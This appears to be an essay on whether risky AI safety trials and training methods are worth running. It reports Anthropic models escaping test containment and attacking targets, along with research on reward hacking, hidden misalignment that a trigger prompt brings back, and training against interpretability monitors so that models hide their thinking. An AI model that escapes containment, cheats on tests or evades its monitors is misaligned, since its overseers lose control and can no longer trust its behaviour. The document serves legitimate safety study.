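Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. During the pause, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who work with unreleased models that have reduced safeguards must now commit to keeping the internet off by default and verifying this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model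 which targets it may attack and monitor each run as it happens. Finally, they must check that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another one.

In a follow-up, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules. It also said that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. Most of the public detail about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which is planning an independent review with METR.

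While the evaluations were stopped, Anthropic learned less about what its unreleased models could do. A permanent ban would have meant losing that information for every later model too. The incidents had shown that the containment was faulty, not that all such tests were too dangerous to run, and Anthropic could work on the containment while the tests were stopped.

### Deciding that a trial is too dangerous

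A trial is too dangerous to run if its worst case is irreparable, its containment depends on unverified assumptions, and no safer source of evidence puts an upper bound on the danger. All three conditions have to hold. If the worst case is reparable, people can weigh the trial's harm against its benefits. If they have verified the containment or have evidence that puts an upper bound on the danger, they can compare the danger with the break-even level from the earlier calculation.

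The cyber incidents were serious, but they don't appear to have been irreparable. Nobody can take back stolen data, but an organisation can replace its passwords and secure its systems. A more capable model that escaped in the same way might do irreparable damage. But if the default could lead to a similar loss, refusing the trial doesn't eliminate that risk, and people have to compare its probability with and without the trial.

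Verifying containment means trying to make it fail. Anthropic now asks its partners to have a model try to escape before the real evaluation begins. This small trial has its own dangers, so the partners are supposed to run it under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Whoever checks the containment should also look for assumptions that several safeguards share, since the July incidents showed that one mistake can defeat more than one safeguard.

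Simulations are often the best way to gather evidence more safely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in scenarios where another AI model imitated every system it tried to use. The model tried to break out and attacked the imitation companies. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment revealed a serious danger without putting any real organisation at risk. It gives less reassurance about the released models, because evidence can limit the danger of a trial only if it covers the conditions in which the worst case could occur.

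A trial that is too dangerous now may become safe enough once someone has verified the containment or found a way to simulate the worst case. People who forbid a trial as too dangerous should still allow research on containment and simulation, because without it they would have no way to find out when the danger had fallen.

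## Training methods that sound harmful and what trials found

A developer could reasonably adopt the rule "never train a model with requests to misbehave", because such training sounds likely to teach a model that misbehaviour is acceptable, or at least to make it readier to obey bad requests. No one is known to have imposed this ban, so it serves here only as a hypothetical example. But researchers have tried the training it would forbid, and their results show how much of the fear was justified and what would have been lost under a ban.

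### Asking for bad behaviour to prevent it

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate, and the responses may teach a good habit and a bad one together. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and includes one test, which checks that the answer for 10 is 2. A function that returns 2 for every number passes. A model that imitates this function learns to write Python but also to cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking* because it earns a good score without doing the task.

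Replacing all the bad responses can be difficult or expensive. *Inoculation prompting* keeps them and changes the training prompts to include a request for the bad behaviour. In the coding example, each prompt includes an instruction to write code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When users give the trained model ordinary prompts, it cheats less than a model trained on the same responses without that instruction.

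Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because training changes a model only as far as it has to. If the request already makes the model cheat, it can match the responses without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. They sketch a rough formula:

Rise in misbehaviour under ordinary prompts = k × (rate in the training responses − rate the request already produces)

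Here k is the share of the training effect that carries over from prompts with the request to prompts without it. Suppose every response cheats and k is 0.8. If the request already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, training adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points of cheating under ordinary prompts. If the added instruction is about something else and produces no cheating, training adds 80 points. (These numbers are invented.)

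The formula predicts that requests which produce more of the bad behaviour before training will protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. The fifth case was a model with no earlier training in following instructions. It did not follow the requests at first, but some of them still protected it, so the formula does not fully explain why the requests work.

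### The first trials

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, each with a different flaw in the training data.

| Model and task | Flaw in the training data | Request during training | Result under ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 (7B), Python problems | Every response cheats on the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | Less cheating and more correct solutions; with two of four requests, the model did better than before training |
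| Llama 3 (8B), scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always score high | Give those reviews higher scores | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma (2B), greatest common divisors | The user's answer is always right, and the response always praises it | Behave as if the user is right | Most such requests reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
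| Qwen 2 (7B), replies to Reddit posts | Replies are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Four of five requests reduced abuse |

The trials compared inoculation with ordinary training on the same data, both with and without a safety instruction added at the time of use. Inoculation consistently did better than the safety instruction. Irrelevant training instructions, such as not to use the language C#, worked much less well. The meaning of the training instruction therefore matters, and most of the benefit cannot come simply from training prompts being different from later ones.

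But the fear behind the rule was partly right. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied more often with other harmful requests. The method can also be sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user was right reduced its agreement with wrong answers, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Longer training may also weaken the protection, and developers have to know which bad behaviour to ask for.

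Whether that extra obedience is a net harm depends on what the inoculated model is compared with. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the coding task on a newer, larger Qwen model. After ordinary training on the flawed data, the model cheated on 96% of new problems, whether or not it was asked to. After a version of inoculation that adds some clean examples, it cheated on 5% under ordinary prompts and 76% when asked. Before any fine-tuning, it had cheated on about 32% when asked. Inoculation thus made the model more likely than the original to cheat when asked, but less likely to cheat, asked or not, than a model trained on the same responses in the ordinary way. The original model is the relevant comparison if a developer can do without the flawed data, and the ordinarily trained model is the relevant one if the developer needs that data.

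Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea without knowing about the first group's work, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to express contempt for humans. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on odd tastes in art and music, which also caused general misalignment. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the general misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

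Tan and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish text with the prompt "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals but was much less likely to respond in Spanish afterwards. The same prompt had no such effect on a model that had not learned about Bob. A matching experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

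Both groups could discard their models afterwards, and the effects appeared as soon as training ended. The weak point was scale, and neither group had tested reinforcement learning, which companies also use to train their models. Later work partly addressed these limits. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team using Anthropic's production training methods found a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple reinforcement learning environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Africa and Holmes cite another study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

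The results also changed how Anthropic trained its models. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A ban inside Anthropic would have prevented that use, but probably not the discovery, since Tan's group came from universities, a research centre and a government institute. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's commercial service, which OpenAI could have closed to such work, but they reproduced some results on Qwen models that anyone can download.

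### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed

Tan and colleagues had noticed that some prompts could still bring out the misalignment, including one that merely mentioned the security of the model's code. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, including Tan, investigated this and found *conditional misalignment*, in which a model behaves well on standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

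Researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. When given some harmless instructions, such as to be truth-seeking, these models gave misaligned answers much more often than the original model or one trained on secure code. A developer who tested them only with the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) left empty would have missed this.

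Another experiment used 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 answers were written in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models that had to use this format said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, and one kept the persona. When the researchers gave the other nine the training prompt again, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also adopted the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the wording.

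The problem was smaller when training looked more like what companies do. In one experiment, models learned to answer trivia questions incorrectly from training prompts that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when the training prompt was used again. When it learned from its own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* training, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts that only resembled the training prompt no longer had any visible effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

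Including the written reasoning that led to each answer also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training prompt was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% in one with it, but the two data sets also differed in other ways. When Dubiński and colleagues removed only the reasoning from the second set, the rate was 6.3%. The reasoning therefore accounts for the fall from 6.3% to 3.1%, and something else about the data or its format accounts for the rest.

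A rule against requests to misbehave would have banned inoculation, and developers might have diluted the bad examples with good ones instead. Like inoculation, dilution can hide misalignment, though it sounds safer. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and used no inoculation. With mixtures of up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

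### What the first result settled

The first trials showed that inoculation reduces misbehaviour under ordinary prompts. Whether a model misbehaves less overall also depends on how often users write something that resembles the training prompt.

In the Hitler experiment, models without inoculation gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time. Inoculated models did so 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the system prompt used in training, so their average would be lower as long as less than about 71% of conversations contained that prompt. Inoculated models claimed to be Hitler roughly 0% of the time without the prompt and 100% with it, so on this measure inoculation is better only if less than 31% of conversations contain the prompt. Both limits are much higher than any likely share of ordinary conversations.

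An average is a poor guide, though, if someone who wants the model to misbehave can search for a prompt that works, or if rare failures do much more damage than common ones. Inoculation may then make accidents less likely but deliberate misuse easier, and the developer has to judge which matters more for the product. Developers also have no reason to fix misbehaviour that they cannot see in tests.

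Later trials have reduced the problem without removing it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) inoculated most of the training examples but gave a small clean set varied, harmless prompts. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of training. When prompts didn't ask for the bad behaviour, it appeared less often than with plain inoculation in all six set-ups. The models still misbehaved when asked to.

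Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new "word" that exists only inside the model. Developers delete it before release so that users cannot type it. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, the old English request made a Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz's method and 0.1% of the time after the new one. The new method failed against flattery and harassment. It also left the bad behaviour inside the model, and in two of the three models tested, an attacker with a copy of the weights could find prompts that brought much of it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports the view that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default but leaves it accessible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar leak when inoculation took place at an earlier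 stage of training.

Under a strict ban, nobody could have found these flaws or repaired them. But inoculation is only one example, and people write about it because it worked. Training on insecure code also sounds harmful, and without inoculation it is. Estimating how often harmful-sounding methods help would require counting the failures too, including the unpublished ones. The case does show that "requests to misbehave" is a poor category for a rule, because the same words can teach a behaviour or prevent it, depending on the responses paired with them.

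### Writing about AI in the training data

Some people worry that AI models learn to misbehave from text about AI that misbehaves. Before fine-tuning, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text in a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes science fiction about evil machines and research papers about deceptive AI, so a developer might adopt a rule that keeps such writing out of the training data.

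In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how this text affects a model. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, all trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

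The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the rest, to test whether the effect would spread. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
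|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which spread to questions they did not cover. The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is much weaker. They raised the score by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. Each condition was a single training run that took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so nobody knows how much two runs on the same text would differ by chance. The six-point rise might be due to chance, but the 36-point effect of the aligned documents is hard to explain that way, especially as adding them late in training also worked.

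The effect of the harmful-looking documents reversed after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When they instead added similar documents near the end of pretraining, some of the models stayed more misaligned after the same further training, so a rule based on either result alone would have been wrong in the other case.

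The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through the further training. When instructed afterward to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding aligned documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The study suggests that developers would do better to add good examples than to remove bad ones. Filtering helped much less than adding aligned documents, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The useful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so a filter that removed every mention of AI misbehaviour would remove them too. The study gives little reason to write less about AI risk, because its filter removed safety research along with general discussion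 of AI and stories about evil machines, and nobody can tell which of them mattered.

Tice and colleagues published their trained models instead of discarding them, along with about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, half of them about misaligned AI. Models this weak pose little danger, and other researchers need them to check the work. But nobody can take back the documents, and they could end up in later models' training data unless developers keep them out.

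It is unclear how far the result applies to frontier models. A model's choice between two written options shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a capable model does over a long task with real tools. The further training also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to train their best models. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, synthetic documents failed to protect a model from becoming misaligned through reward hacking, although the model's answers suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief.

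Companies can investigate this without pretraining a new model for each test. Tice's study added one billion tokens of training at the end of pretraining, half of them about aligned AI. This reduced misaligned choices after further training to 15%, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout pretraining. A developer could give a copy of a frontier model the same extra training before its usual further training, test it on long tasks, and then delete the copy. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites an OpenAI post from March 2026 on how far such training generalises, so at least one frontier developer has taken up the question.

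## Using a model's internals in training, a technique called forbidden

Nobody is known to have banned inoculation prompting, but some people in AI safety want to forbid another training method. It relies on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability tools turn some of the network's internal activity into measurements, such as a score for how likely the model is to be lying.

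Developers can use these readings to check a finished model. The disputed proposal is to use them in training as well. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in pirate-speak. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can show which concepts each text would strengthen, and Goodfire wants developers to be able to teach the arithmetic without the pirate-speak. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might select what another model should learn from each example.

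*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) covers a class of methods that includes penalising a model directly for a bad reading of its internals, making that reading part of its reward in reinforcement learning, and altering its internal activity while it trains.

### How the technique got its name

The name comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He says that developers may train a model on its final output, but should never train it on how it reached that output or on what a tool reveals about that process. Developers need the tools to detect misbehavior, and he expects a model trained against them to learn to hide its thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

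Experiments have found that training against a monitoring signal can make the signal less reliable while the misbehaviour continues. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model's written reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor sees only the model's outputs. Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's work on this problem, which he called excellent. OpenAI had to do what his rule forbids in general to get its experimental evidence, so a ban that covered experiments would have ruled out some of the best support for the rule.

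OpenAI itself made a narrower recommendation. It advised against strong, direct pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, and hoped that later research would find a way to avoid the drawback. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a similarly qualified norm, asking developers to prefer, "all else equal", not to train a model's reasoning to look nice.

Mowshowitz admits that his rule is hard to follow. If a developer fixes only the flaws that a monitor reveals, later training may still favour flaws that the monitor misses. Almost any use of a monitor puts some pressure on the model, so a rule against all such pressure would make the monitor nearly useless. Supporters of the rule therefore have to decide how much pressure to allow.

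The phrase came up again when Goodfire published its essay. On 6 February 2026, a forum post called *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applied it to the company's plans and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published his defence of the research the next day.

### The held-out test

Supporters of the ban want to keep interpretability as a *held-out test* that plays no part in training. An exam measures what students know only if they haven't seen the questions, and a detector may likewise stop measuring honesty once a model has been trained to satisfy it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt to produce an unbiased hiring system by punishing a model whenever a tool detects the concept of race. The model still earns rewards for completing its tasks, so if the concept helps with them, the model may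 keep using it in a form the tool doesn't recognise.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of which misbehave. A detector recognises 18 of those 20 and raises no false alarms. If the developer uses it as a test and discards the 18, then 2 of the remaining 82 models misbehave, or 2.4%. If the developer uses the detector in training instead, this might cure 10 of the 18 and teach the other 8 to pass. All 100 models now look fine, but 10 of them misbehave. To do as well as the test, training would have to cure about 98% of the models that the detector recognises. (These numbers are invented.)

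Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Tools used in training run constantly, so they have to use little compute, while a developer can examine a model much more thoroughly before release. In the example, a second detector that detects 80% of the 10 remaining bad models would leave 2 bad models among 92, or 2.2%. But if both detectors have similar blind spots and the second detects only 20%, 8 of the 98 models left would still misbehave. Goodfire acknowledges this limitation, since its tools may all depend on some shared principle. Keeping both detectors for testing would reduce the rate to about 0.5%, but the developer would have to discard about 20 models instead of 8, and frontier models are very expensive to train.

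Goodfire's first proof of concept used a detector of hallucinations, or invented facts, as a source of reward, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire staff members. Goodfire says the method reduced hallucinations and that the detector could still find them in the trained model. The company takes this as a warning against rejecting solutions before anyone has explored them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that developed the method, and a detector that still works after training against hallucinations might not work after training against deception.

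The held-out-test argument is an objection to using the technique. Supporters of the ban need a further argument to oppose research on it, because training a small research model against a detector may spoil the detector for that model but does no damage to other models. Nanda's best guess is that they oppose the research because they think the technique is likely enough to be harmful, and research is likely enough to lead frontier laboratories to adopt it.

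### Nanda's case for research

Nanda's first premise is that he doesn't know whether using the technique in frontier training would be net positive. He thinks it could be very helpful, because developers sometimes care about things that are hard to judge from behaviour alone. For example, they might want to reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, and not just because someone was watching.

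His next premise is that the answer depends on facts nobody has established. He doesn't know whether training against one detector would also break quite different tools, whether researchers could build a new detector for the finished model, or whether the technique would achieve anything that existing methods can't.

He then argues that laboratories are not about to adopt the technique. Their training systems are highly optimised, and he expects adding interpretability tools to be such a "massive pain" that they would do it only for a large benefit and with serious political will. He concludes that not doing the research would be a clear mistake. He even thinks it would be hard, at present, to do research in this area that clearly does more harm than good, because work aimed purely at making models more capable would still teach people something about safety.

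These premises cover most of the earlier argument against forbidding a trial. But Nanda says less about whether laboratories would act on a bad result, and his critics focus on that question.

He also questions whether the ban protects much. He has no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments as experimental. If interpretability turns out to be a poor test, keeping it out of training achieves little. But the ban might protect something valuable later, as the tools improve.

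Nanda thinks some versions of the technique are more dangerous than others. Training tends to find the easiest solution that earns a good score. If a model can do well only by getting around a detector, the detector has to be extremely robust. If there is also an honest way to do well, getting around the detector only has to be harder than learning the honest way. He worries more about versions that keep updating the detector during training, since these might produce a model that no later detector can read. One commenter objected that he had not shown this would happen. He replied that updating the detector puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable.

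### What the critics replied

Nanda had complained of a double standard. He argued that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, so he saw no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. A commenter replied that the difference is in what developers can still check. After training on a model's outputs, they can still examine its reasoning, and after training on its reasoning, they can still examine its internals. If they train on the internals too and the misbehaviour disappears from view, they may have nothing left to check.

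Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools, some of which might keep working when others fail. He conceded that they might all prove fragile, but he didn't want to assume so. The same disagreement underlies the debate over Goodfire's proposal to split the tools between training and testing. Researchers could test the question by training a small model against one tool and seeing which others still work.

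Other commenters doubted that adoption was far off. One asked why a laboratory couldn't simply run a detector during the later stages of training and add its score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be "only fairly annoying". Another commenter expected the work to take a few days at most. Nanda pointed out that some ordinary reward models, which score outputs during training, already resemble a detector attached to a model's last layer. He thought this suggested that the technique is feasible, but also that a version of it had already been used without seriously harming interpretability. I think the exchange weakens his premise that adoption is not imminent, at least for the simplest versions.

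The commenters also disagreed with Nanda about which version would do more damage. He was less worried about adding a detector's score to the reward than about penalising the model directly for a bad reading. One commenter guessed the opposite, because a model trained through rewards might learn to avoid many detectors instead of just one. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than argue about it. Since knowledgeable people made opposite guesses here, a small experiment would have a good chance of changing someone's mind.

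The burden-of-proof objection concerns what laboratories would do with the research. A commenter argued that laboratories will use a helpful method on the assumption that "maybe it doesn't" make models hide their misbehaviour, unless someone has already shown that it does. The commenter called this burden of proof unreasonable and "inverted", citing Anthropic's early training against chains of thought and the paper that OpenAI had to write to show the danger. Laboratories would be strongly tempted to use a technique that seemed to stop reward hacking, even if nobody had a detector kept out of training to confirm that the cheating had stopped.

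Nanda replied that such harm would be easy to show. Even if Goodfire never checked for it, someone else could, and he would probably ask a junior researcher to do it. But he added that it would not be enough for critics to show that models hide their misbehaviour. They would also have to show either that the technique had failed at its job or that the tools it had broken were important. He said this was easier to argue for chains of thought, because they are obviously useful. His answer leaves most of the burden on the critics, who may find it hard to prove the value of tools that are still immature.

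Experience with chains of thought gives the critics some support. Redwood Research observes that Anthropic did not rely much on reading chains of thought for the claims in its risk report, so protecting them was not a top priority. Redwood does not consider the resulting accidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. If other companies behave similarly, they will protect interpretability carefully only once their own safety claims depend on it, and by then they may already have trained against it.

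### Forbidding the technique only under conditions

Some people would allow the technique in some circumstances. One forum user proposed that developers could train against interpretability tools once, as long as they did no further training to make the model more capable. The proposer argues that one round removes the misbehaviour the tools can detect, but that many rounds with other training in between may act like natural selection and favour misbehaviour they can't detect. Developers would have to run their safety tests on a copy saved before the interpretability training, and release that copy as widely as the new one. They could also run both copies side by side on important work and watch the older one for signs of trouble.

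This would preserve the test, but it might leave little for the technique to correct. In the earlier example, a developer that discarded every model whose older copy failed the test would have no detectable misbehaviour left to train away. So the proposal helps mainly with faults that the developer would otherwise tolerate. The proposer also doubts that a company would shut down both copies if it caught the older one misbehaving.

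Another condition is that developers keep some methods in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from April 2026, tentatively favours using more measures of good behaviour in training, and asks which ones developers should save for evaluation. The discussion in *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, posted that July, includes a similar warning that the serious problems begin when a developer trains on every reliable method it has. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's warning but suggests that some versions of the technique might fix many problems with almost no loss of interpretability. For the hypothetical detector, that would mean fixing at least 98% of the models it detects, and nobody knows whether any version comes close.

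The permission could also depend on how the AI works. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) calls the argument against the technique "100% right" for straightforward use on language models, but he defends research on a different design, loosely based on the human brain, which keeps beliefs separate from desires. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, because someone can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering. In his design, the reward would depend on a reading of the system's beliefs but would directly change only its desires, so training would put less pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that the system could still stumble on a deceptive plan that escaped detection and learn to repeat it. He calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed", which justifies studying it but not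 using it.

### Where the two sides part

Nanda and several critics agree on more than the phrase "most forbidden" suggests. Goodfire says that its proposed safeguards are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. Tom McGrath, one of its founders, said in an online discussion that he would endorse the technique in such a run only if someone found a strong solution to the testing problem. One critic then supported studying the effects, but doubted that a company with a product to sell should do it.

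They still disagree about whether research can stay separate from use. Under Nanda's post, a commenter wondered how Goodfire could justify its investors' hopes of more than $1.2 billion in future profits without helping to train frontier models. Nanda thought frontier laboratories would be poor customers, because there are only about five and he doubted that any of them would pay much more than $25 million for something its own staff could work out. He expected companies that adapt open models to be a better market. McGrath also thought the leading laboratories were unlikely to be major customers, but he did not rule them out, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools.

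By July 2026, Goodfire had announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and had used it to reproduce its own method of rewarding a model according to a detector. The research reached a commercial platform about five months after the essay. This makes it harder to treat the research as separate from use, though it doesn't show that any frontier laboratory has adopted the method.

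People also disagree about how much can be learned from small experiments. Nanda reassured a critic that Goodfire could not hand a laboratory a finished method, because the laboratory would still have to find the exact recipe for its own model. But if methods don't carry over easily, evidence about their safety may not either. Goodfire says it needs to understand how the techniques' effectiveness changes with model size. As with other trials on weak systems, we would probably learn more from a bad result than from a good one.

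Who bears the burden of proof matters most if laboratories might adopt the technique without waiting for outside research. In the earlier example with equal stakes, a trial was worth 1 − 5r, where r was the chance that people would use the strategy despite a bad result. That assumed nobody would use it without a trial. If laboratories would use it untested with probability u, then refusing the trial is worth −4u, because blind use is worth −4. The trial is the better choice as long as

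r < 0.2 + 0.8u

If laboratories would never use the technique without outside research (u = 0), r must be below 20%. If there is a 50% chance that they would (u = 50%), r can be as high as 60%. Nanda thinks a sufficiently motivated laboratory could develop the technique by itself, which implies a larger u. Critics who think outside research would prompt adoption have to assume a smaller u.

The claim that laboratories will use anything not shown to be harmful therefore gives the critics a reason to want some of this research. If the claim is true, u is high, and a clear demonstration of harm might stop a laboratory that would otherwise have used the technique. The claim is a better argument against developing and selling the technique than against looking for its harms. But researchers have to build a working version to look for those harms, and a laboratory could copy that version and ignore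 the warning.

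## Slowing AI development, a strategy long dismissed

Nobody can test a slower AI industry the way researchers can test a disputed training method, on a small model that they delete afterwards. For years, many people who feared AI barely discussed whether slowing it would help. Grace complained about this in December 2022. The people around her agreed that they shouldn't actively speed AI up, but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. She thought they were applying a double standard, because they were willing to spend many years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI but considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade enough people not to build a dangerous one.

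Grace described only her own part of a large field and noted that some people were already working on similar ideas under other names. She did not claim to know whether slowing AI would be good or bad overall. She tentatively guessed that some near-term measures would be good, though she could have concluded otherwise, and she mainly argued that people should think about the question.

### The reasons people gave

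Many people feared an arms race. If advocates slow down the United States, or the companies most willing to listen, less careful developers may get there first. Grace replied with some simple games. In an ordinary arms race, building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is some probability p of a disaster that costs both sides 10. Building alone is then worth

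(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−11) = 9 − 20p

If the other side waits, waiting is worth 0, so building is better only if p is below 45%. If the other side builds, waiting is worth −10 and building is worth −1 − 10p, so building is better unless p is above 90%. When p is between 45% and 90%, each side should do whatever it expects the other to do.

Grace chose the payoffs for illustration, and she points out that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building the AI. If the loss from disaster is set at 100 instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8%, but the upper limit stays at 90%, because waiting doesn't remove the danger when the other side goes ahead anyway. So over most of the range, the best choice depends on what each side believes about its rival. Her more elaborate model includes a case in which one side should put everything into safety, even though this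 ends its chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival and this benefit outweighs the lost chance of winning. She says these models probably aren't very good, but they support her claim that racing is not obviously right.

Other people thought slowing AI was futile because it would only postpone disaster by a few years. Grace replied that a couple of years could be worth a lot, because safety research would continue, governments would change, and public opinion might shift. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

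Some also worried that campaigning to slow AI would lose researchers' goodwill. Steven Byrnes, for example, expected regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace answered that most researchers do not want to destroy the world, and that the median researcher in one survey put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. If researchers did resent such campaigns, people outside the safety field could still run them.

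She was less worried than others about ignorant regulators, because slowing something down takes little understanding. That seems true of the pace of AI in general, but a clumsy rule could slow careful companies more than careless ones, and it would then be unclear whether the rule did more good than harm. Some people also told her that faster development might be safer, for instance because safety research works best on the most advanced systems. She thought such arguments could go either way and did not try to settle them.

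### How readers responded

One reviewer, writing later on a forum for AI safety researchers, called the essay one of the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer guessed that it had been very influential, since many people took up slowing AI as a goal around that time. If so, an argument persuaded people to abandon an unwritten norm against slowing AI before anyone had tested the strategy.

The reviewer thought most of Grace's arguments were good but disliked some of the advocacy that followed. Much of it relied on complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, which would also justify opposing many technologies that the reviewer considers good. The reviewer believes that technological progress has driven humanity's success, and so has a strong presumption against stopping it. On this view, a campaign might succeed in slowing AI but leave people reasoning worse about technology.

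Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that delay can create an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that developers can draw on when they resume. Suppose that better chips and algorithms together double the effective computing power a developer can afford every D months. After T months without large training runs, the next run could be larger than the last by a factor of

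2^(T/D)

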